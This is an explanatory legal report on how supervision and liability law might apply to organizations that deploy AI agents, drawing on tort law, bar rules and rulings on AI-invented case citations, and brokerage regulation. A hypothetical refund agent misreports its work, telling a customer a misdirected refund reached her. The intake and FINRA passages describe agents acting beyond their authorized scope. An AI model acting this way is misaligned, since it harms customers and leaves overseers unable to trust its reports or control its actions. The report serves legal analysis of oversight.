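# Supervisory duties as a model for the obligations of organizations that deploy AI agents

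## How the law assigns responsibility for delegated work

Delegation means giving a task to someone else while keeping an interest in the result. Nearly every organization does it. Shops hire drivers, hospitals hire nurses, and law firms hand research to junior staff. Delegation creates a problem for the law because the person who gains from the work is not the person who does it. If a worker's mistake injures an outsider, the worker may have no money or may have left the scene. The organization chose the worker and profits from the work, but it may not have been careless.

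Courts in common law countries can hold an organization liable for a worker's mistake in three ways. A court can find that the organization breached a duty to supervise, which makes it liable for its own carelessness in choosing, instructing, monitoring or correcting the worker. It can impose vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. Or it can find that the organization had a nondelegable duty, which means the organization may delegate the work but is still liable if whoever does it is careless. Organizations now delegate work to AI agents, software that plans and acts with little human involvement, and which kind of liability a court applies largely determines who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

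### Negligence

All three routes usually start from negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless person owed that care. For example, a furniture shop's delivery driver might run a red light while on the phone to the shop about the next drop-off and hit a pedestrian. To recover from the driver, the pedestrian must show that the driver owed them a duty of care, that the driver breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the loss is one courts will compensate. These elements are much the same across the common law world, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) prepared with a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community.

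A breach is a failure to meet the standard of care. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), one of the model instructions that California judges give to jurors, includes a collection of decisions on that standard. Most courts define it only as the conduct of a reasonably prudent person in like circumstances, because ordinary care in one setting may be negligence in another. Drivers can apply the standard easily because everyone knows what a red light means, but for a new kind of work nobody can look it up in advance, and a court may settle it only after an accident.

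The claim is limited to foreseeable harm, which means harm of a type that a reasonable person would have anticipated, even if the way it came about was a surprise. IMDA's group discussed a company that uses an AI agent to trade for it. The company might never foresee that the agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it would foresee that the agent could lose people money, and that may be enough. The group conceded that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the way it came about.

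Victims who have lost only money may also be unable to recover in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract). In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the defendant had no tort duty to guard against purely economic losses, meaning losses that do not result from an injury to a person or property. Customers can often sue on a contract instead, but outsiders generally cannot.

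### Three ways to reach the employer

The pedestrian would probably rather sue the shop, which is more likely than the driver to have money and insurance. One way is to claim that the shop itself was negligent. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 426. Negligent Hiring, Supervision, or Retention of Employee* (2025) lists what the claimant must prove: that the worker was unfit or posed some other particular risk, that the employer knew or should have known this, that the risk led to the harm, and that the employer's negligence in hiring, supervising or keeping the worker was a substantial factor in the harm. If customers had complained for months that the driver used a phone at the wheel, and the shop did nothing, the claim looks strong. If the shop checked the driver's record, gave proper training and heard no complaints, it has a defense, and the pedestrian gets nothing from the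 shop on this claim.

How far that defense extends depends on what an employer "should have known", and the California decisions differ on this. One appeal court required proof that a supervisor already knew of the worker's propensity for the bad act. Another held that no identical earlier event is necessary, so long as a prudent person would have foreseen injuries of the same general type if safeguards were inadequate. A clean record nearly ends the claim under the first test but is only evidence under the second.

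The worker's fault still matters when the employer is also at fault. In decisions collected by the UNC School of Government, North Carolina courts describe negligent supervision as a wrong "entirely independent" of vicarious liability, but they still require the claimant to show that the employee committed a tort.

Under vicarious liability, the pedestrian must show that the driver was at fault but does not have to show that the shop was. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3703. Legal Relationship Not Disputed* (2023), once jurors find that the employee was acting within the scope of employment, the employer is responsible for the harm that the employee's negligence caused. Scope of employment covers acts tied closely enough to the job, and the phone call helps the pedestrian establish that tie. A decision cited in the Council's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment*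 treats work calls while driving as a continuum, in which the clearest case is an employee who is on the phone for work at the moment of the accident. The shop can still argue that the driver took proper care, had gone off on a private errand, or was never its employee, but it cannot escape liability by showing that it trained and supervised the driver well.

When both claims are available, vicarious liability tends to make the other redundant. The Judicial Council of California cites *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), a state Supreme Court case on employers that admit vicarious liability for a driver's negligence. Such an employer is liable for whatever share of fault the jury assigns to the driver, and a separate finding of careless hiring adds nothing to the compensation, though evidence of the employer's own misconduct can still affect punitive damages. A duty to supervise therefore matters most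 where vicarious liability is unavailable.

A nondelegable duty attaches to the task, whoever performs it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty* (2025), the claimant must prove that the defendant hired someone for a job that such a duty covers, that the person hired broke the duty, and that this was a substantial factor in the harm. Whether the duty exists is a question for the judge, who may find it in a statute, a regulation, a contract or earlier decisions. (In England the leading test comes from the Supreme Court's 2013 judgment in *Woodland*.)

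In California, the duty to maintain a vehicle's brakes is nondelegable. If the shop's van fails to stop because a garage botched a repair, the shop cannot avoid liability just by showing that it chose a reputable garage. It must also show that nobody it hired to inspect or repair the brakes was negligent. This defense distinguishes the rule from strict liability, which requires no proof of anyone's fault. California courts treat nondelegable duties as a form of vicarious liability and justify them as a way to ensure that someone who can pay for harm caused by the activity is liable for it.

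### When the driver is a contractor

Now suppose that the shop has no drivers and books a self-employed courier who owns a van. If the same accident happens, the pedestrian is in a much worse position. The Ninth Circuit's *4.14 Independent Contractor*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, defines an independent contractor as someone who performs services for another person who neither controls nor has the right to control the manner and means of the work. Someone who hires a contractor is not liable to others for what the contractor does or fails to do, unless a nondelegable duty applies. The pedestrian can sue the courier, but to hold the shop liable must show either that a nondelegable duty applies or that the shop chose the courier carelessly, a claim that California law appears to allow.

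Responsibility for delegated work therefore depends heavily on whether the worker is an employee or a contractor. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3704. Existence of “Employee” Status Disputed* (2025), the most important factor is whether the hirer has the right to control how the worker does the job, rather than only the right to specify the result. The right counts even if the hirer never used it, and a power to dismiss the worker without cause is strong evidence of it. Jurors also weigh who supplied the tools, whether pay was by the hour or by the job, how much skill the work took, and whether it was part of the hirer's regular business. They are warned not to simply count these factors, and the label in the contract does not decide the matter.

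The High Court of Australia's *Hollis v Vabu Pty Ltd* (2001) shows how contested the line between employees and contractors can be. In December 1994, a cyclist on a Sydney footpath knocked down Gary Hollis, who needed knee surgery and never fully recovered the use of the knee. The cyclist left and was never identified, but his jacket bore the words "Crisis Couriers", the trading name of a company called Vabu. The trial judge and the New South Wales Court of Appeal followed an earlier tax case about Vabu and treated its couriers as contractors, partly because they provided and maintained their own bicycles. Both courts therefore held that Vabu was not liable to Hollis.

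The High Court reversed that result and awarded Hollis A$176,313. Five judges held in a joint judgment that the couriers were employees. The couriers could not refuse jobs or bargain over rates, they wore Vabu's uniform, and a controller at its base allocated their work by radio. The judges asked whether the worker represents the hirer in the hirer's business or carries on a business of his own. They did not rely on benefit to the hirer alone, because employees and contractors both work for the hirer's benefit.

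Courts have been slow to find a fully satisfactory reason for making a faultless employer pay. The Supreme Court of Canada has raised two concerns that support doing so. Victims need a just and practical remedy, and an employer that must pay has a reason to organize its work more safely, even where a court could not call the existing arrangements negligent.

*Hollis* also touched on the other two routes, negligent supervision and nondelegable duty. Vabu had known for some time that a significant number of its couriers broke traffic rules and endangered pedestrians. A negligent supervision claim needs that kind of knowledge, though Hollis did not win on that basis. Hollis argued that Vabu owed a nondelegable duty, but the Court of Appeal rejected the argument, with one judge dissenting, because the courier business was not inherently dangerous to other street users. The High Court found it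 unnecessary to decide the question.

Delivery apps have revived the dispute. In England, a relationship "akin to employment" can be enough for vicarious liability, and a pianist sued Deliveroo on that basis after a collision with a rider who was allegedly delivering for it. The pianist's solicitor describes the case in *Deliveroo rider collision claim highlights important vicarious liability issues* (Gill, 2026). According to Gill, Deliveroo relied on contract terms that let riders turn down jobs and send substitutes, then accepted a settlement offer shortly before the hearing of its application to end the claim early. Deliveroo did not admit liability and the settlement set no precedent, so whether the company is vicariously liable for its riders remains undecided.

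### Legal agents and AI agents

Lawyers and computer scientists mean different things by "agent". Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take the legal definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees to have another person, the agent, act for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent owes the principal loyalty.

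A legal agent need not be an employee. California courts accept that one person can be both a legal agent and an independent contractor, as the Judicial Council of California notes. The principal may also be vicariously liable for a wrong that the legal agent commits within the scope of the agency, even if the principal was not at fault, according to a decision cited in the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 3705. Existence of “Agency” Relationship Disputed*.

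The computer science definition of an agent requires neither consent nor loyalty. Desai and Riedl use a textbook definition in which an agent is a system that selects the action that should score best on a set measure of performance, given its inputs so far and its built-in knowledge. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that current systems cannot form a true agency relationship, partly because they cannot consent to one. Whether a court might still treat such software as a legal agent or an employee is a separate question. A Canadian tribunal faced that question in 2024 in a case about an airline's chatbot.

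An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps toward a goal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to "copilots" that produce content on request and AI agents to "autopilots". For example, a language model can write an itinerary for a family holiday, and an AI agent can book it. The deployer is the organization that puts an AI agent to work for its own purposes, and the developer is the organization that builds the model or the agent. One company can be both, and other firms may supply the tools or the platform.

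IMDA's group singled out three features that bear on liability:

- **Autonomy** is the degree to which the software runs without human intervention between the instruction and the outcome. The less people intervene, the harder it becomes to say who is accountable for the result.
- **Planning** is the capacity to break a goal into smaller tasks, choose among courses of action and adapt when one fails. An AI agent can therefore pursue a wrong plan that no person wrote.
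- **Action through tools** means that the software changes things itself, for instance by updating a database or running code, where earlier generative AI mostly produced text for a person to act on. The range of tools usually determines how much harm a malfunction can do.

The injured pedestrian could sue the driver. But an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so anyone it harms has to seek compensation from the deployer, the developer or another company involved.

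### A refund that goes wrong

Businesses already use AI agents for customer service. In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs an AI agent on its website that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. A supplier developed the underlying model. The retailer wrote the agent's instructions, connected the agent to its order records and payment system, and chose to let it issue refunds without an employee's approval.

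A customer returns a faulty armchair and asks for a refund. The retailer's AI agent correctly finds the order, checks it against the returns policy and approves the refund, but then pays the money into another customer's account. It tells the first customer that the refund has reached her and closes the case. She was counting on the money for her rent, and her rent payment fails. No employee sees the exchange until she complains.

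## Law firms: supervision rules and invented citations

A law firm, unlike the retailer in the refund example, has a professional code that tells it how closely to watch its AI agent. Nearly every US state models its rules of professional conduct on those of the American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, and two of the ABA's Model Rules deal with supervision. Judges have recently had many occasions to examine how firms supervise, because lawyers keep filing briefs that cite cases an AI model made up. Most of these errors came from chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Typically a person copied the chatbot's text into a document and filed it, so the judges' decisions concern software with much less freedom than an AI agent has.

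### What the rules require

Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers help from nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside investigators. The two rules have the same structure.

Under the wording Kansas adopted, in Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance*, partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has "measures giving reasonable assurance" that a nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with a lawyer's professional obligations. A lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with those obligations.

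The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022) also makes a lawyer personally responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it or knowingly ratified it. A partner, manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if they learned of the misconduct in time to avoid or reduce the damage but did not take reasonable steps to do so.

Suppose a paralegal pastes an invented case into a draft. A managing partner who never adopted an AI policy may have breached the duty to have firm-wide measures. A supervising associate who never looks at the paralegal's work may have breached the duty of direct supervision. If the associate spots the fake case the night before the hearing and says nothing, the associate is responsible for the false citation itself. But if the firm had sensible measures and the associate supervised with care, neither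 the partner nor the associate has broken Rule 5.3, even though the paralegal made a mistake. In this respect the rules resemble negligent supervision rather than vicarious liability.

In 2012, the ABA changed "Nonlawyer Assistants" in the title of Rule 5.3 to "Nonlawyer Assistance", after a commission studied how technology and outsourcing were changing legal work. It also added commentary on outside services, such as document management and online storage of client files. The new title is broad enough to include software. But the rule itself still applies to "a nonlawyer employed or retained by or associated with a lawyer" and to that "person's conduct", which doesn't describe an AI agent well.

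In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. It did not need to resolve this question because it applied the supervision rules to the people who use and oversee the software. Managers should set clear policies on which uses the firm permits, and supervisors should see that lawyers and staff are trained and follow the policies. For tools bought from a vendor, the committee pointed to its earlier advice on outsourcing and cloud storage, which tells lawyers to look into a provider's reliability and security.

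### Bar opinions on AI agents

State bars have since begun to address AI agents. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (February 2026) covers software that talks to potential clients on a law firm's website. In its example, a lawyer gives an AI agent the goal of getting someone to become a client, and the agent might decide to send an engagement letter without asking anyone. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes, so the letter could leave the lawyer with duties to a stranger.

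The bar permits such software with conditions. Lawyers should investigate the vendor and any other software the product relies on. They should review all the chatbot's communications so they can correct misstatements promptly. It would also be "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for actions the software takes on its own.

NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), a post on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, reads the opinion as applying the supervisory duty in Rule 5.3 to the company that provides the service, not to the AI agent as an "assistant". Most of the opinion fits that reading, but the bar also relied on Rule 5.3 when it recommended approval of the software's own actions. The difference could matter to a firm that builds its own AI agent and so has no service provider to supervise.

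California's ethics committee avoided the problem by relying on the duty of competence. In a footnote to the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it wrote that this duty requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents". Rules 5.1 and 5.3 then cover the firm's policies and the people who use the software. Before deploying an AI agent, a lawyer must understand when it can act without a prompt, what data it can reach and what safeguards it has. Lawyers must not let the agent file documents or communicate with a court by itself, and they must provide more oversight as its autonomy increases.

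This guidance goes further than the rule changes California has proposed. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* reports that the state's Supreme Court asked the committee to address agentic AI, but the draft amendments never use the term. Alabama has also relied on existing duties. The National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) describes an opinion that covers both generative AI and AI agents and creates no new obligations.

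### How many cases there are

The best-known list of invented citations is Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By June 4, 2026, it had 1,545, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). It grew by about five cases a day after mid-December, though some of the additions may be older decisions. In Britain, the barrister Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

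Charlotin mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. Many of those parties had no lawyer, so these counts do not measure failed supervision. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that attributes most of the year's AI-related errors in British proceedings to people representing themselves.

The cause of invented citations is not always clear either. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief in *State v. Smith*. The lawyer could not explain them and denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) pointed out that a different tracker listed the case as an AI incident anyway. The court did not determine where the citations came from. It removed them and the arguments that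 relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify the authorities they cite whether or not they use AI.

### Whom the courts have punished

Some courts have looked beyond the person who used the AI tool. The most detailed decision of this kind is *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Lawyers at Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 they filed two motions that contained five false citations in total.

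William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations that he had found with ChatGPT and had not checked. Cranford proofread the additions for typos and grammar, then signed and filed the motions. He did not normally check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, the partner who led the practice group, trusted both men. He did not review one motion and briefly scanned the other, paying little attention to the legal authorities because Reeves had already reviewed it.

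Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She thought the modest fines other courts had imposed were too weak to deter anyone. The ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that she also ordered the three to disclose the sanctions to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. Two colleagues whose names appeared on the motions were not sanctioned. One had received drafts by email but said he had not worked on them, and Cranford had added the other's name by mistake.

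Manasco did not sanction Butler Snow either, writing that the firm had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". Since June 2023 it had required lawyers to get written permission before using tools like ChatGPT for research, and to check every result by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew about these limits and ignored them. After the error was discovered, the firm paid 28 lawyers from another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and they found no other fabrications.

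How well these measures worked is debatable. They depended on lawyers obeying a policy, and the group's habits made it unlikely that anyone would catch a partner who didn't. Butler Snow later promised to check every citation before filing and to make clear that junior lawyers must verify whatever they sign, even if a senior lawyer wrote it.

It may also have helped the firm that both motions concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. If the lawyer breaks the rule, the court must normally hold the firm jointly responsible. However, Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions. A court can still use its inherent power to punish misconduct, but only if it finds bad faith or something equivalent. That would have been difficult to show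 against a firm that had been warning its lawyers for two years.

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming punished lawyers who had signed a colleague's work without reading it. Rudwin Ayala had used his firm's own AI tool to add cases to a motion, and eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The judge fined Ayala $3,000 and withdrew his permission to appear in the case. He fined the two other signers $1,000 each because a signer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. He did not sanction the firm.

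A decision in Los Angeles had the opposite result. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at a second firm, who used it in the brief without knowing where the research came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. When the special master (a person the court appoints to handle part of a case) questioned two citations, the lawyers filed a corrected brief that still contained AI-generated errors. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,100 but spared the individual lawyers, who had admitted what happened and apologized. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes a later corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

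England's High Court has directed its warnings at the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the court dealt with two cases together. In one, the barrister Sarah Forey had cited nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. Victor Amadigwe, a solicitor who ran a law center, was also acting for the man and supervising a paralegal. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI.

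The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone else's. They compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility when relying on a trainee's work. They referred Forey and both solicitors to their regulators but took no action against the paralegal. The New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reported that the judges decided against contempt proceedings. Forey was very junior, and the judges thought questions remained about how others had supervised her and assigned her work.

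The court also said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands and complies with their duties when using AI. The profession can expect the court to ask at future hearings of this kind whether its leaders have done so. A policy that covers only chatbots may not be enough. In late 2026 the High Court criticized a senior crown prosecutor for citing an imaginary case. According to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter, the citation came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search.

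The decisions support a fairly settled rule for individuals that whoever signs a filing must verify its citations, regardless of which colleague or tool supplied them. The rule for firms is less settled. A firm needs measures that work in practice, but Butler Snow escaped sanctions with a policy that a partner had ignored, the firms in *Lacey* paid because nobody had checked the citations, and the English court has so far mostly issued a warning.

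### When AI agents work faster than lawyers can read

The State Bar of California holds lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Lawyers can probably meet this requirement for court filings even when they use very fast software, because a lawyer must sign each document and firms can limit how many they file. Checking that a case exists is also quick, and software can help. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* mentions an automated reference checker that Charlotin offers.

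Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer. One of the false citations in *Johnson* used the name of a real decision about criminal sentencing to support a point about discovery. Specialist research tools also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Newer tools may well do better, but a lawyer who signs a filing still has to read the cases it cites.

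Work that nobody signs is harder to supervise. The Oregon State Bar advises lawyers to read all of an AI agent's conversations with potential clients. If a firm's agent holds 400 of these over a weekend, reading them at five minutes each would take a lawyer more than 33 hours.

The firm could read a sample instead. In Formal Opinion 512, the ABA's committee similarly said that a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set showed that the tool's summaries were accurate. Sampling works well for measuring common errors but often misses rare ones. If the AI agent wrongly told four of the 400 people that the firm would take their case, a random sample of 20 conversations would miss all four about 81% of the time. Those four people might then let a legal deadline pass because they believed they had a lawyer.

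Another option is to make the AI agent stop for approval before any important step. A commentary in the National Law Review recommends that firms define what an AI agent may do, record its decisions and require "a human sign-off on anything consequential". The intake agent could then ask questions and fill in forms all weekend, but a lawyer would have to approve each engagement letter. The lawyer's workload would depend on the number of letters rather than the number of conversations.

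This approach has weaknesses too. Someone has to decide in advance which steps are consequential. In the example, the harm came from a sentence in a conversation, not from a letter. Approval can also become a formality, because people who review long runs of correct work tend to pay less attention.

Outside court filings, a duty to check every output probably cannot last unless firms slow their AI agents to the speed at which their lawyers can review the work. A firm could choose to do that, and the rules don't entitle it to run the software at full speed. But Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require only reasonable efforts and reasonable assurance, which leaves room for a mixture of testing, sampling and approval.

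### Discipline and damages

A lawyer who breaks a supervision rule faces professional discipline, such as a reprimand, a suspension or the loss of the license to practice. Discipline does not compensate the client. Courts can make lawyers pay costs that their conduct caused, but in *Ayinde* an earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law center to pay £2,000 each to the council, the client's opponent.

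A client who wants damages must usually sue for malpractice, which in most cases means professional negligence. According to the ABA's introduction to the Model Rules, breaking a rule does not by itself give anyone a right to sue or create a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty, but it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the applicable standard of conduct. In England, the Bar Council has warned barristers, in guidance that the High Court quoted, that careless use of AI could lead to negligence claims.

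One of the four people in the intake example could use the rules this way. She could argue, probably through an expert witness, that Rule 5.3 and the bar opinions show how a careful firm would have monitored its AI agent. The firm's own AI policy could help her if nobody had followed it. She would still have to prove that the firm owed her a duty and that she would have won something if it had filed her claim on time.

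Such evidence matters most when vicarious liability is unavailable, for example because the AI agent made the mistake and no lawyer at the firm was careless. If the firm had a nondelegable duty, the plaintiff would not have to show that the firm itself supervised badly. New York's highest court has imposed such a duty on law firms that hire process servers to deliver court papers.

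## Brokerage firms and boards: liability for a weak system of supervision

Butler Snow escaped sanctions in *Johnson v. Dunn* because it had a sensible policy on AI, even though a partner ignored it and his colleagues were unlikely to catch him. A US brokerage firm in that position would have a harder time avoiding punishment, because its regulators can penalize it for a supervisory system that is badly designed or that nobody follows, sometimes before any customer has lost money. The main regulators are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight.

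### What a brokerage firm must have in place

FINRA's main rule on supervision, *3110. Supervision*, requires every member firm to maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. This standard applies to the system as a whole, so a firm with a bad system breaks the rule even if none of its brokers cheats a customer, and a broker's cheating does not by itself mean that the firm broke the rule.

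Rule 3110 is more specific than the bar rules for law firms, which leave most of the details to the firm. A brokerage firm must put its procedures in writing, keep them current and enforce them. It must name a registered principal (a manager with a FINRA qualification) to supervise each type of business, and assign every registered broker to a particular supervisor. Supervisors generally can't review their own work or report to the people they supervise. At least once a year, the firm must review all its businesses and inspect every office that supervises others. It must inspect smaller branches at least every three years, normally using someone who doesn't work there.

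A principal must also review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. FINRA's commentary on the rule allows a risk-based system, in which the principal concentrates on the transactions most likely to involve violations instead of reading all of them. Brokerage firms therefore already have an officially accepted way to supervise more work than their reviewers can read, though they must be able to defend how they choose what to review.

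Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 allows the SEC to censure a firm, restrict its activities, or suspend or revoke its registration if the firm failed reasonably to supervise a person who violated securities law. To have a defense, the firm must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect such a violation as far as practicable. It must also have carried out its duties under those procedures without reasonable cause to believe that anyone was disregarding them.

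Suppose a broker trades excessively in a retired customer's account to earn commissions. The firm's software flags accounts with unusually heavy trading, and a supervisor must call the customer about each flag. The firm has a good defense if the broker stayed just below the threshold and the supervisor made every required call. It will probably lose that defense if the software flagged the account four times and the supervisor closed each flag without calling, even if the firm's manual is good.

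This provision is hard to apply to an AI agent because the SEC has to identify another person who committed a violation, and an AI agent is not a legal person. If the firm's AI agent had made the excessive trades by itself, the SEC might need to build its case around an employee who set up the agent carelessly, or use a rule that applies directly to the firm. Rule 3110 is more useful here because it requires procedures for a firm's types of business as well as for the people who work there. Trading for customers is a type of business regardless of who or what places the orders.

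### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC has already fined a firm, Knight Capital, $12 million for its software's errors. Knight was a broker-dealer, a firm that trades both for customers and for itself, and it used an automated router to send orders to stock exchanges. On August 1, 2012, the software placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

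The trouble began when Knight installed new code on the router to take part in an upcoming New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. According to the SEC's order, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers and nobody else checked the installation, so old, defective code remained on that server. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that orders eligible for the new program triggered the defect. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The SEC (2013) found that it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

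By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had unwanted net holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, according to the order as quoted by Courthouse News. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions and nearly went bankrupt.

Advisor.ca reports that before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and did not act on them, but the SEC still treated them as a missed opportunity to catch the error before trading began.

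The SEC brought the case under its 2010 market access rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that firms with direct access to an exchange must establish, document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures that are reasonably designed to manage the risks of that access. The controls must be able to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be errors or duplicates. The firm must regularly review whether its controls work.

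Knight's controls had several gaps:

- **Orders leaving the router.** Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders reached the market, such as a comparison between the orders entering the router and those leaving it.
- **Capital limits.** Knight had a tool that monitored its financial risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the tool was not linked to order entry. Orders continued after the firm had passed its own limits.
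- **Installing code.** Knight's procedures for installing and testing new code on the router were inadequate, and they did not require a second technician to check the work.
- **Emergencies.** Employees had too little written guidance on handling a serious malfunction. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which made things worse.

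In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost on the trades, to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule. NYU's database of SEC enforcement actions also lists a censure, an order to stop violating the rule and a requirement to hire an independent consultant. Because Knight settled, no court tested the SEC's interpretation of the rule.

Knight's router followed fixed code, whereas an AI agent can choose a course of action that nobody programmed. But the SEC's case against Knight relied on missing limits, poor testing and ignored warnings, and the SEC could have proved all of these without explaining why the software behaved as it did. The same approach could work against a firm whose AI agent placed the orders, even if nobody could reconstruct the agent's reasoning.

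### FINRA's advice on AI agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, released on December 9, 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Its chapter *GenAI* reminds firms that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. The chapter warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give them, or take so many steps that it is hard to trace how they reached a result. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to require human involvement, how to record what an agent does and how to restrict it. Some firms use generative AI to help supervise their business, and FINRA advised that their procedures might need to address the model's reliability and accuracy.

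In January 2026, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that traditional supervision assumes. An experienced broker, for example, might notice that an instruction makes no sense for a particular customer, even if no written procedure covers it. Firms were beginning to explore using AI agents to watch for market manipulation, write software and execute trades. Ruppert's post created no new requirements.

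FINRA's 2027 report, published on December 7, 2026, makes more specific suggestions. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards include narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an AI agent down. FINRA also suggests keeping AI agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. A firm that followed this last suggestion could not run the trade execution agents that Ruppert described eleven months earlier.

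Firms can depart from these suggestions without automatically breaking Rule 3110. But if an AI agent with access to the trading system caused a loss like Knight's, the firm would have to explain why its supervisory system was reasonably designed without a safeguard that its regulator had recommended. Courts might one day ask deployers outside finance for similar explanations.

### Senior managers in the UK

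In the UK, financial regulators can also hold an individual manager responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm divides its key areas of business among named senior managers, who are approved by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and records what each one is responsible for. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the FCA can take action against the manager responsible for that area under the "duty of responsibility". The FCA must prove that the manager did not take "reasonable steps", meaning the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take.

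The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change consumer finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) considers how well the duty will work as people hand over more decisions to AI. It divides AI use into five levels by the human's remaining role. At the first three, a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it or makes a decision after receiving its recommendation. Mills concluded that the regime works well for these uses.

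At the fourth level, an AI system prepares an action and a person authorizes it, which makes oversight harder. At the fifth, the system acts within set limits while a person monitors the results. Mills expects that managers at this level will struggle to show meaningful control, although it will still be clear which manager is accountable.

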